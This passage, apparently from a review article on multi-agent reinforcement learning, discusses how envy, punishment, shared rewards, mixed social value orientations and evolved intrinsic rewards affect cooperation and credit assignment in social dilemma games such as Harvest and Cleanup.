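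The theory also fits the most striking result only loosely, because it treats every cooperator as envious, while in the experiment one envious agent in five was enough. With a single punisher, k_D depends on how much of the map that agent can patrol and how well it aims, and the equations include neither.

### Whether the fines fall on defectors

Hughes and colleagues give two reasons to expect fines to fall mainly on defectors. First, avoiding the punisher may be cooperative in Harvest, because an agent that leaves a contested patch lets the apples there regrow. Second, agents that fine have reason not to fine one another, for fear of retaliation. The second reason can't explain the result with one envious agent, since the other four agents are selfish and gain nothing directly by fining it in return.

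An envious agent reacts to any agent that is ahead, whether or not that agent has over-harvested, so envy should be as unreliable a signal of harmful behaviour as guilt. It may work anyway because enforcement in this game does not need to be accurate. A fine that hits the wrong agent can still drive a harvester away from the apples, much as the time-out beam did in the twelve-player game.

Retaliation is a greater danger when all five agents are envious. If an agent is level with the other four, a fine puts it 50 behind each of them. At α = 5, its envy penalty is 250 on that step alone, and it can reduce this penalty by firing at them. In experiments from 2026, some groups of envious agents did fire at one another.

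In other games, the effect of punishment clearly depends on punishing the right actions. Tang, Kong and colleagues gave each agent a network that identifies harmful actions by others, then replaced it with an untrained one. The group's reward fell from about 120 to 32 in a game where four agents share the benefit of clearing snow but only the agent that clears it has reward deducted for doing so. It fell from about 25 to almost zero in the Coin Game, where two agents each get 1 for taking any coin, but taking a coin of the partner's colour reduces the partner's reward by 2.

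The assumption failed for the language models tested in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). They played a public goods game in which people contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round when they can punish one another. The models contributed slightly less when they could punish, at every model size tested, and those that contributed more received more punishment.

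### Which behaviour agents learn first

Guilt can sustain cooperation only if some agents already cooperate, and envy helps only if there are defectors to punish. Hughes and colleagues argue that this explains why guilt worked better in Cleanup and envy in Harvest, since agents first learn to cooperate in Cleanup and to defect in Harvest.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* followed selfish agents through training in the twelve-player Harvest game, and their behaviour passed through three phases. For about 900 episodes, they wandered and ate whatever apples they came across. They were too unskilled to over-harvest, so apples stayed plentiful and the group's return was close to the highest it ever reached. They then learned to harvest efficiently and stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less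 than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The return began to recover after about 1,500 episodes, as agents learned to tag their rivals.

The case for Cleanup is weaker. Agents must do some cleaning before they can learn anything about eating apples. But they can clean by chance without having learned a policy for it, and in Willis and colleagues' experiments even a lone agent needed an easier version of the game to learn one.

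Hughes and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that Harvest requires agents to refrain from an action while Cleanup requires them to take one. A fine can make an agent stop eating, which is enough in Harvest. In Cleanup, an agent that leaves the orchard to escape fines contributes nothing unless it then cleans.

The two games differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to settle which explanation is right. A reviewer of the paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) similarly objected that the experiments did not show a benefit beyond selected games and settings. A more direct test would start guilty agents in Harvest with policies already trained to hold back. Guilt should help preserve that restraint if the order of learning is what matters, but the agents should drift back to over-harvesting if the problem is that guilt is a noisy signal in Harvest.

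### Learning to punish and learning to hold back

Hughes and colleagues repeated their delay test on the envy penalty. When the penalty arrived late, agents did not learn to police effectively. Envy improved apple consumption only when the penalty coincided with the over-harvesting.

This is stronger evidence for an effect on learning than the same test with guilt in Cleanup, where discounting alone might have made a late penalty too weak to deter free-riding. In the earlier example, hitting a rival 4 ahead brought relief worth about 28 and lost the agent 1. A delay of 100 steps would reduce the relief to about 10, so an agent that understood the game would still fire. But the delay makes it harder to learn that firing brings relief. An agent may also feel the envy only after the rival has moved out of range.

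However, the test delayed only the punisher's envy and kept the fines immediate. It shows that the timing of envy matters for learning to punish, but it does not show whether the timing of a fine helps its target learn to hold back.

The four selfish agents have the same preferences as before, but their incentives have changed. They now risk losing 50 for an apple worth 1, so even an agent that knew the game perfectly would eat less near an effective punisher. Envy makes punishing both worthwhile and learnable for one agent, and that agent's fines make over-harvesting unprofitable for the rest.

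Another experiment removed the social dilemma to test whether punishment can also work purely as a training signal. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), eight agents foraged for berries that each gave a reward of 4. One of the 24 kinds was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate it, the agent's reward per berry fell to 1. The poison harmed only the agent that ate it, so even a selfish agent had reason to avoid it. But to learn this, an agent had to connect the harm to one berry among the many it had eaten earlier, and agents without help never did.

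In a second version, an agent that ate the poisonous berry was marked with a different colour, visible to the others. When an agent hit a marked agent with a punishing beam, the target lost 35 units of reward and the shooter gained 15. The agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and then began to avoid the berry. Punishment helped them learn to avoid it, although doing so was worthwhile even without punishment.

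Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The group earned more reward in the middle of training, even with the losses from punishment included, probably because agents had more opportunities to practise enforcing and obeying rules. This advantage had disappeared by the end of training. Punishment was easier in their game than in Harvest because the game rewarded punishers and marked offenders. In Harvest, envy is the only motive to punish, and nothing marks an agent that has eaten the last apple in a patch.

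Incentives to cooperate are not always enough, even when punishment is reliable. Tang, Kong and colleagues studied a repeated game in which five agents each choose whether to put 1 into a pool, which the game triples and splits equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution and so loses 0.4. If each of the other four takes δ from an agent that doesn't contribute, contributing is better when

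4δ > 0.4

or δ > 0.1. What an agent spends on punishing others does not enter this comparison, because it is the same whether or not the agent contributes. Yet at δ = 0.2, the agents learned to cooperate fully only when a full-strength punishment cost the punisher 0.4 or less. At δ = 0.3 or above, they did so at every cost tested, up to 1.4. Costly punishment thus made cooperation harder to learn even where the incentives favoured it.

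*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) found that when punishments were severe, either widespread cooperation or almost complete defection could persist across a range of costs, depending on the learners' history.

### Agents that learn whom to punish

Envy requires every agent to see the others' rewards, which may be private. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) replaces this information with a public record of who punished whom and in what situation. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent receives an internal reward for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicts the group would punish, and a larger internal penalty for punishing any other behaviour.

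One of the two test games was a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, where apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. An agent's colour shows which kind it last cleaned and turns grey when it eats. The classifier raised the group's return even after counting losses from punishment. The agents punished one another more often than before, so the gain came from better use of the beam. Punishment can therefore support active work as well as restraint, at least when free-riders are easy to recognise and punishers have a reason to target them. Envy's failure in the original Cleanup does not mean that punishment is useless there.

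The agents can also learn a bad rule. In the other game, they share a field where a colour of berry grows faster the more of the field it occupies. Half of the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, but some groups settled on blue, which nobody prefers, because punishment early in training happened to push them towards it. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because otherwise the group's return rose early and then fell. They suggest that once an offence becomes rare, the classifier may receive too few examples to keep identifying it correctly.

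Tang, Kong and colleagues instead let each agent work out from its own reward which actions by others hurt it. The agent scales its punishments to the harm and punishes less often if earlier punishments haven't reduced defection. This method produced the highest rewards in their four grid games, although those rewards don't include the cost of punishing. They also tested a norm-learning method like Vinitsky and colleagues'. In the Coin Game, both agents using it ended up punishing every action to collect the internal reward, and neither learned to pick up coins.

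## Sharing reward across a group: a stronger motive and a noisier signal

Envy makes agents punish one another, and the fines can cost a group more than its cooperation is worth. A designer who controls every agent can avoid this by giving each one a stake in everybody's reward. In a group of n agents, each with prosocial weight w, the utility of agent i is

Uᵢ = (1 − w) rᵢ + w/(n − 1) × Σⱼ rⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents. At w = (n − 1)/n, which is 0.8 for five agents, each agent values every other agent's reward exactly as much as its own. Many papers call this full sharing a team reward or common reward.

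Full sharing removes the conflict of interest by giving all the agents the same objective. None can gain by lowering the group's total, and the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium. So if a group does better when its agents share only part of their rewards, the reason must be that full sharing made good policies harder to learn, rather than anything to do with incentives. Several experiments in Cleanup suggest that full sharing has this effect.

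### Rewards an agent did not cause

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, described two ways a team reward can mislead a learner. The first, which they called spurious rewards, affects agents that learn independently. If an agent is turning in circles when a teammate it cannot see scores, the algorithm makes it more likely to turn in circles again.

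The second is the lazy agent problem, which they found mainly when a single central learner controlled all the agents. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's random exploration gets in its way and lowers the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do very little. They compare this to a two-player soccer team with goals as its reward. The team scores less often when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting. This is the right choice given the players' current skills, but it keeps the weaker player from improving, so the team never has two good scorers.

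Their remedy was a network that learns to split the team's expected return into a sum with one term per agent, where each term depends only on what that agent observes and does. Each agent then acts on its own term. In Guo and colleagues' tests on nine social dilemmas, the method beat selfish PPO agents in several, including Commons Harvest. In Cleanup, however, its agents removed only about 14 units of pollution, compared with 9 for selfish PPO agents and 110 for PPO agents with full sharing. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the simple sum, which can't represent complicated interactions between agents. In their version of Cleanup, for example, cleaning does little unless at least three agents do it. The network also learns by a different algorithm from PPO, which may account for part of the gap.

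### How much noise sharing adds

Simple statistics show why a shared reward is harder to learn from. Suppose that the returns of five agents vary independently from episode to episode, each with variance σ². One agent changes its behaviour in a way that raises its own return by δ and leaves the others' returns alone. If it plays m episodes with the change and m without, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/m). For the effect to be twice that size, the agent needs

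m = 8σ²/δ²

With σ = 10 and δ = 5, an agent that receives only its own return needs 32 episodes of each kind to detect the effect of its action. An agent that receives only the total of all five returns needs 160, five times as many, because the effect is still δ but the variance of the total is 5σ². In their work on Stag Hunts, Peysakhovich and Lerer had named this noise as a drawback of prosocial agents.

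Giving each agent the average instead of the total makes no difference, because it divides both the effect and the noise by five. *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) describes the problem as a shrinking signal. An apple worth r to a lone agent adds only r/n to each agent's reward in a group of n, and in a very large group the shared reward hardly varies. A designer could undo the shrinking by multiplying every reward by n, but each agent's effect would still be harder to detect in a larger group, because the effect on the average shrinks in proportion to n while the noise shrinks only in proportion to √n.

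The factor of five is only a benchmark. The total reward varies less than the calculation assumes if agents compete for the same apples, since one agent's gain is often another's loss, and more if they succeed and fail together. A critic can also remove some of the noise by predicting what the teammates will earn. Guo and colleagues trained agents using PPO with full reward sharing and a critic that receives every agent's observations. These agents cleaned more of the river in Cleanup than agents with ordinary critics, but their training was less stable, and they did worse in two of the other games.

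Partial sharing adds much less noise. If an agent values its own reward ρ times as much as each other agent's, the number of episodes it needs rises by a factor of

1 + (n − 1)/ρ²

For seven agents, this factor is 7 with full sharing (ρ = 1), 2.5 when ρ = 2, and about 1.4 when ρ = 4.

This calculation applies to actions that affect only the agent's own return, such as eating an apple that nobody else would have reached. The calculation is different for cleaning the river, because most of the benefit goes to other agents. A selfish cleaner's reward reflects little of that benefit, and giving more weight to its own reward only adds noise. Of the settings from ρ = 1 upwards, full sharing therefore gives the clearest signal for learning to clean and the weakest for learning to pick apples. One might expect a group with full sharing to end up with too many cleaners.

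### How much sharing a game needs

The minimum sharing needed to resolve a dilemma depends on the game. Willis and colleagues measure it with the self-interest level, s*. If each agent keeps a share s = 1 − w of its own reward, s* is the largest s at which every agent does better by cooperating than by defecting. It lies between 1/n, which is full sharing, and 1, where even selfish agents cooperate.

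In a one-move game, the level follows directly from the payoffs. If defecting gains an agent G and costs each of the others L, cooperating is better when (1 − s)L > sG, so

s* = L / (G + L)

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3, so s* is 0.75. This matches the threshold of w = 0.25 found earlier.

Willis and colleagues also give an example in which agents can cooperate partially. Each of n agents has a dollar and can put any part of it into a pool, which the game multiplies by k and splits equally. The multiplier k equals k₁ for contributions up to a certain amount and a smaller k₂ beyond it. Putting in a dollar lowers an agent's utility by s and returns k/n through the pool, because everyone receives the same amount. With five agents, k₁ = 3 and k₂ = 2, agents contribute up to the limit once s is below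 0.6, and contribute everything once s is below 0.4.

Nobody can calculate s* this way for a grid game, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They wanted any failure to reflect incentives rather than poor learning, so they taught the agents the necessary skills first. They started with one agent and added players one at a time until the game was full. In Cleanup, the first agent had already learned to clean and harvest in the easier version with capped pollution.

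All of this pretraining used selfish rewards. The researchers then increased reward sharing in steps, from ρ = 20 down to ρ = 1, with 9,000 episodes at each step. They started from selfish policies because these should be the hardest to change. If even these agents become cooperative, selfish play is probably no longer stable. They estimated s* as the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any setting.

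### Commons Harvest and Cleanup

During pretraining in Commons Harvest, groups of five or more selfish agents exhausted the apples. Willis and colleagues' explanation is that an agent gets the whole reward for each apple it eats, but the whole group shares the loss when over-harvesting slows regrowth. An agent bears half of that loss in a pair, but only a seventh in a group of seven.

Sharing restored cooperation in all five runs once s fell to 0.29. The average total was 540 apples at that level, compared with 295 at s = 0.33, so the self-interest level lies between 0.29 and 0.33. At s = 0.46, the average was 208 with a standard deviation of 231, which means cooperation had recovered in some runs while agents in others were still collecting few apples.

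A rough calculation suggests that a group that already cooperates might need less sharing. Suppose that leaving an apple on the tree eventually produces H more apples, which the group shares equally. A selfish agent gives up 1 apple and gets back H/n, so it holds back if n is smaller than H. Since groups of four held back and groups of five did not, H would be between 4 and 5. An agent in a group of seven should then hold back whenever s is below H/7, which is between 0.57 and 0.71. The measured level is about half that. The calculation treats H as fixed, but leaving an apple achieves little when six selfish agents are ready to eat it. Agents that begin in a selfish group may therefore need more sharing to start cooperating than to continue.

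Even with full sharing, the seven agents together collected less than one agent had collected alone. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if one had used the policy it learned alone while the other six waited in an empty corner. Those six would count as lazy by the usual definition, even though their waiting would have improved the result. Since full sharing had removed any conflict of interest, the agents' remaining problem was a failure to learn to coordinate.

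In Cleanup, the total was highest at s = 0.25 (4,613 apples), and Willis and colleagues put the self-interest level between 0.25 and 0.29. This suggests that Cleanup needs slightly more sharing than Commons Harvest, but the difference depends on the cut-off for statistical significance. They counted the total at s = 0.29 (4,173) as worse because its p-value of 0.06 was below their cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same range, 0.29 to 0.33.

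In recordings of Cleanup made at the end of pretraining, three selfish agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left to eat when apples appeared, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full-time and ate nothing.

Selfish agents without such pretraining earned an average of zero in Guo and colleagues' Cleanup. The two results aren't directly comparable because the games differ in several ways, including how many agents must clean before apples grow. But the results suggest selfish agents that have never learned to clean can look much less cooperative than their incentives would make them.

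### A game with nothing for sharing to fix

The third game, Externality Mushrooms, has no self-interest level. Picking green mushrooms is the better strategy even for a selfish agent, but PPO agents found it only when the researchers added players gradually. This helped because a lone agent gets 2 from a green mushroom and 1 from a red one, so it learns to prefer green. When two players share the green reward, the eater gets 1 from either color, and with five players it gets only 0.4 from green. Agents can keep their preference for green after its immediate advantage has gone.

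Once the agents had learned this, performance fell slightly as reward sharing increased. In the Schelling diagram, the group earned most when one of the five agents used the policy labelled as defecting, so the game doesn't meet Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma.

Guo and colleagues got a different result in their version of the game, where the agents had no curriculum. Selfish groups earned 232, while groups earned 415 when each agent valued its own reward twice as much as each other agent's (ρ = 2). With sharing, a red mushroom is worth s to the agent that eats it, while a green one is still worth 0.4 because every agent receives the same amount. Green therefore gives the larger immediate reward when s is below 0.4, and with five agents at ρ = 2, s is 0.33.

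Sharing may thus have had the same effect as the curriculum, by giving agents an immediate reason to make a choice that was already worthwhile in the long run. If so, this is a clear case of a social preference helping agents learn even though they didn't need it as a motive. But the versions have different regrowth rules, and Guo and colleagues did not check whether green is the best selfish choice in theirs. A direct test would be to train agents with shared rewards, then restore selfish rewards and see whether they keep picking green.

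### When partial sharing beats full sharing

Guo and colleagues trained agents at five levels of sharing in each game. The table gives the average returns in five of the nine games, with the columns showing how much an agent valued its own reward relative to each other agent's:

| Game | Selfish | 4 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 4 : 3 | 1 : 1 (full sharing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
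| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Commons Harvest (open) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Full sharing reduced the return most in Cleanup, where it was 970, 45 per cent lower than the 1,780 at 2 : 1. That gap is large even though the runs varied a great deal at 2 : 1 and 4 : 3, with standard deviations of 340 and 410. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive makes credit assignment easier.

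Willis and colleagues found a much smaller loss among agents that already knew how to clean and harvest. Going from 2 : 1 to 4 : 3 lowered their average total by 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The same change lowered the average in Guo and colleagues' study by 26 per cent. This difference would fit with noise mainly hindering agents that are still learning the basic skills, though the studies also differ in other ways.

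In Commons Harvest, by contrast, returns kept rising as sharing increased, up to full sharing. Agents there easily learn to eat apples but have difficulty learning to leave some. Most of the benefit of leaving apples goes to other agents, so an agent can detect that benefit more easily when reward is fully shared.

Gift Refinement gained even more from full sharing. Agents collect tokens that they can either consume, for a reward of 1 each, or give away. A gift triples the number of tokens, and each token can pass through two such gifts. At 2 : 1, where an agent's own reward counts twice as much as another's, giving away a token is already worth 1.5 times as much to the giver as consuming it, provided the receiver consumes the tokens. Under full sharing, it is worth 3 times as much. Guo and colleagues conclude that the incentive to free-ride must be particularly strong in this game, but the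 larger advantage under full sharing may simply be easier to learn from, especially as the receiver may consume the tokens much later.

### Too many cleaners

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, looked more closely at what goes wrong in Cleanup. They divided six PPO agents into three teams of two. An agent's "credo" is how much weight it gives to its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole group's average reward, with the three weights adding up to 1. They tested all 21 combinations of weights in steps of 0.2, running each one eight times.

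With all the weight on the group's average reward, the agents earned about 230 each per episode. Moving 0.2 of that weight to their own reward raised this to about 306, an increase of 33 per cent. In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and two picked apples, compared with two cleaning and four picking when the agents were slightly self-interested.

Radke and colleagues explain that the four cleaners received enough reward from the two pickers' apples to have little pressure to learn picking. Every agent would have received more under the better division of labour, so full sharing gave them all an incentive to reach it, but they failed to learn it. Having too many cleaners also fits the noise calculation, in which the benefit of picking apples is hardest to detect under full sharing.

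In a group of six, an agent that puts a weight of 0.2 on its own reward and 0.8 on the group average values its own apple 2.5 times as much as another agent's, because its own reward is also part of the average. Willis and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both got their best Cleanup results at a ratio of 2:1. The noise factor for six agents is 6 with full sharing but only 1.8 at 2.5:1, so moderate self-interest removes most of the extra noise. The studies agree less precisely than they appear to, because each tested only a few ratios. Among the credos without a team weight, Radke and colleagues tested nothing between 1:1 and 2.5:1, or between 2.5:1 and 5:1.

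### Sharing within smaller teams

Sharing fully but with fewer agents also reduces the noise. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, compared six selfish agents in Cleanup with one team of six, two teams of three and three teams of two. The two-team and three-team arrangements both earned more than the single team, even though their teams had conflicting interests. In both, the six agents usually settled into two cleaners and four pickers.

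With three teams of two, however, one team typically sent both its members to the orchard while each of the other teams provided a cleaner. The free-riding team earned more, so rewards were less equal than with two teams of three. Dividing the group made good roles easier to learn but brought back part of the social dilemma.

Sharing can also help agents discover useful work that earns them nothing directly. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, illustrate this with a game that has two places. Visiting the first earns nothing but makes a reward available at the second. A lone agent therefore gets no reward when it visits the first place, but an agent with a teammate at the second may receive half of the teammate's reward at that moment. Such shared rewards become more likely as the team grows, but the researchers also prove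 that the information in the team's reward falls towards zero.

They then trained agents on a version with two added useless places. A single agent achieved 25 per cent of the best possible reward, and a pair achieved 67 per cent. Each further teammate added less than the one before. Members of larger teams went to the first place too often and collected the reward too rarely, the same imbalance as having too many cleaners.

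The explanation for the early benefit has a weakness. An agent also receives a teammate's reward when it is standing in a useless place, so by itself that reward is as spurious as the rewards Sunehag and colleagues described. The reward can teach an agent to visit the first place only because rewards stop when nobody goes there.

In Cleanup, Radke and colleagues found the highest team reward in teams of two or four agents. In teams of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them tended to clean the same stretch of river. Each team in this experiment was the whole population, so larger teams also put more agents on the map. The earlier experiment, which had six agents in every condition, is better evidence about the effect of sharing itself.

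Noise can also favour cooperation by hiding the benefit of defecting. In the credo study, 25 agents in five teams played a Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly chosen partners. Cooperating reduced an agent's own reward by 1 and gave its partner 5, and each agent could see which team its partner belonged to. For agents rewarded only with their team's average, the best policy was to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else. Nearly all of them learned to cooperate with everyone, while selfish agents quickly learned to defect.

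Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing made rewards less variable and that play with teammates gave a strong signal to cooperate. A related explanation follows from the noise calculation. Defecting against an outsider raised an agent's own reward by 1 but its team's average by only 0.2, which the results of four teammates could easily hide. The agent's network may then have applied what it had learned with teammates to outsiders. If so, the agents cooperated partly because they had failed to learn a more profitable policy, and better credit assignment might have made them less cooperative.

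### Language models that already have the skills

Language models can separate skill from motive more fully than Willis and colleagues' curriculum does. A model that can already follow a game's rules and name either move doesn't have to discover cooperation by random exploration, so training can focus on which move it chooses.

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, by Tennant and colleagues, proposes fine-tuning large language models with social and moral rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses a simpler method on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers defined one utility function for a self-interested player and another for a moral player, who gives some weight to what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They calculated the best choices under each function in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then trained the model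 to reproduce them. Because the training data contain the right answers, the model has no credit assignment problem. The method can change what a model chooses, but it doesn't test whether a social preference makes cooperation easier to discover.

The same problem arises when language models learn from a shared reward. In *COSAC* (2026), several models answer the same multiple-choice question and receive one reward as a team. Under one rule, the reward is the fraction of models that answer correctly. Under a second, consensus rule, the team earns that fraction only if its most common answer is correct, and otherwise earns nothing. A method that estimates each model's contribution learned best under both rules and under a mixture of the two. Its lead was largest under the consensus rule, where the value of one model's answer depends most on the others' answers. The test used only ten questions,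 but it shows that models with the basic skills can still benefit from a clearer signal about their own contribution.

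## Populations with mixed or evolved preferences

In the reward-sharing experiments, every agent in a group usually gave the same weight to the others' rewards. Identical preferences don't determine who cleans the river and who picks apples, so the agents have to work that out by trial and error. If their preferences differ, some agents have more reason than others to clean, which earns no direct reward. Mixing preferences also changes the partners each agent trains with, which can affect what the agent learns even if its own objective stays the same.

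### Thirty agents with different targets

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew a new group of five for each episode. Each agent received the game's reward minus a penalty for deviating from its target social value orientation (SVO), an angle that describes how reward should be divided between itself and others. They set the penalty's strength, k, to 0.2 in one game and 0.1 in the other, the values at which a uniform population of altruists earned the most reward.

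The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. A patch never regrows once an agent eats its last apple, so cooperating in HarvestPatch mostly means leaving that apple uneaten.

In each uniform population, all 30 agents had the same target, either 0° (selfish), 45° (equal shares) or 90° (everything to the others). In each mixed population, the targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. In a mixed population averaging 75°, then, all the agents were fairly altruistic, but to different degrees.

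| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

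The uniform altruists earned the most in HarvestPatch, but most of the reward went to a few of them. Their equality score was 0.29, which is what a population would get if 29 per cent of its agents shared all the reward equally and the rest got nothing. Most agents held back from eating, while a few went against their own preference and specialised in eating what the others left. McKee and colleagues see this as a form of the lazy agent problem, because the specialists kept to one role whatever group they were in.

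They therefore also compared median returns, which are low when most agents earn little. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. (These figures fit the table only if its returns are totals for all 30 agents.) Mohamed and colleagues (2026) similarly reported the lowest return in the group as well as the total, because their most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing.

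McKee and colleagues recorded 100 episodes from one successful mixed population in each game to see how the preferences affected behaviour. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches. In Cleanup, each extra degree in an agent's target was associated with about 1.7 more units of pollution cleaned per episode, or about 25 units for a 15° difference. Agents with higher targets were also more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples.

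These results show that an agent's target affects its behaviour, but they do not show that mixing targets made the populations successful. McKee and colleagues never trained a uniform population at 75°. They tested both mixed and uniform populations only at an average of 45°, where the two earned similar amounts. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets slightly raised the median return in HarvestPatch when the average was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup.

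Under the SVO formula, a 75° target could help even without diversity. An agent with a 90° target meets it by eating nothing while the others eat, so eating an apple adds to its penalty. In the same position, an agent with a 75° target is 15° away from its target, and eating a little brings it closer. It reaches the target when the others earn, on average, 3.7 times as much as it does. A uniform 75° population might therefore avoid splitting into a few agents that eat and many that get nothing. Until someone trains one, it is unclear whether the improvement in Cleanup from 564 to 1,939 came from the target, the mixture or both.

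### Starting a convention and finishing it

Agents can also have different preferences about their own outcomes. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied 24 agents that placed no value on one another's rewards but differed in which colour of berry they preferred. In the default version, each agent got a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other berry.

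The field has 685 plants, divided equally among five colours. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, as in the field where Vinitsky and colleagues later studied punishment. Agents can replant unripe berries in a different colour, but replanting earns no reward and takes time away from eating. Agents eat the most when the whole field is one colour, but they don't all prefer the same colour.

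Köster and colleagues divided the difficulty into a start-up problem and a free-rider problem. The start-up problem arises when few agents have begun to contribute. An agent that plants red may be wasting its time, since the others may plant green or nothing. The free-rider problem arises later, when enough agents have contributed for berries to ripen quickly. Each agent then does better by eating and leaving the remaining planting to others. In a Schelling diagram, the start-up problem corresponds to fear at the left end and the free-rider problem to greed at the right.

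To separate the two problems, the researchers varied the tastes and the starting field:

| Agents' tastes | Field at the start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | One colour | Highest return |
| Four equal groups | One colour | Highest return |
| All the same | Five colours | Planting stops when about 58% of the field is one colour |
| Four equal groups | Five colours | Lowest return, with groups competing over what to plant |

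The third row isolates the free-rider problem, because these agents had nothing to disagree about. They still stopped planting well before the field was a single colour. The fourth row adds the start-up problem.

The four groups were unable to reach a convention from a mixed field, but the second row shows that they could keep one despite their different tastes. When the field started out all yellow, agents that preferred other colours quickly learned not to replant it. Köster and colleagues also proved, under some assumptions about growth and tastes, that a field of any single colour is a Nash equilibrium. An agent that replants part of it in its favourite colour loses more from the slower growth of the main colour than it gains.

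The size of the largest group strongly affected whether a convention formed. Agents did very little useful planting when that group was small, but once it passed a threshold, their planting could rise quickly until free-riding stopped the increase. In a longer run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, each group first planted its own colour. The blue group and later the yellow group then learned to plant red, the largest group's favourite.

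Köster and colleagues also tested four groups of equal size, with one colour brighter than the rest. The brighter colour became the most common, although brightness did not affect any agent's reward. The agents' networks respond more strongly to brighter inputs, so a feature that affected only learning determined which convention emerged.

Two groups whose members all got a reward of 3 for their favourite colour did better than a group whose members got between 2 and 5, with the same average. The researchers had expected a few enthusiasts to help the mixed group get started. In Cleanup, some agents need to clean while others eat, so differences between them can help them divide the work. Differences are less useful in the berry field, where a group succeeds when all its members plant the same colour.

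### Letting selection choose the preference

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the agents' preferences. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang and colleagues instead evolved them through a form of natural selection. Each agent's reward was the game's reward plus the output of a small reward network. In the main version, the network's inputs were the reward traces of all five players in the episode.

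Each agent learned its policy quickly from the combined reward, while the reward networks changed slowly. The training program replaced less successful networks with copies of better ones and sometimes altered the copies at random. Success depended only on apples and fines, so a preference could spread only if it led to behaviour that earned reward in the game itself.

Wang and colleagues used a population of 50 agents and compared several ways of grouping them and assigning reward networks:

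| How agents were grouped | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| At random | One per agent, selected on that agent's return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| With others of similar cooperativeness | None | No better in either game |
| With others of similar cooperativeness | One per agent, selected on that agent's return | High in both games |
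| At random | One shared by all five players, selected on the group's total return | High in both games |

A short calculation shows why selection on individual success fails under random grouping. Suppose a preference leads the agents that have it to do work that costs each of them c and gives the other four players a total benefit of B. Let p be the average share of such helpers among a helper's co-players, and q their share among a non-helper's co-players. Helpers then earn pB − c on average, and non-helpers earn qB. Helpers do better only when

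(p − q) × B > c

Random grouping makes p and q almost equal, so helpers earn less than non-helpers no matter how large B is. The preference dies out even though everyone would earn more if everyone had it. Grouping cooperative agents together makes p larger than q, which lets the preference spread if B is large enough.

Such grouping needs a reliable measure of cooperativeness. Wang and colleagues measured it in Cleanup by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in the last episode, and in Harvest by how far an agent's return fell below the group's average. They point out that agents can't normally observe such honest signals.

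When all five players share one reward network, they need no signal. They all have the preference, so none can profit from lacking it, and the reward networks compete on how much their groups earn. Sharing the network also addresses a weakness of guilt, which worked in Cleanup only when most of the group had it.

Grouping agents by cooperativeness had no effect without reward networks, probably because an agent that cleans gets better partners only in later episodes, while its learning algorithm counts only rewards within the current one. The evolved reward gave agents an incentive to clean that they could detect within an episode.

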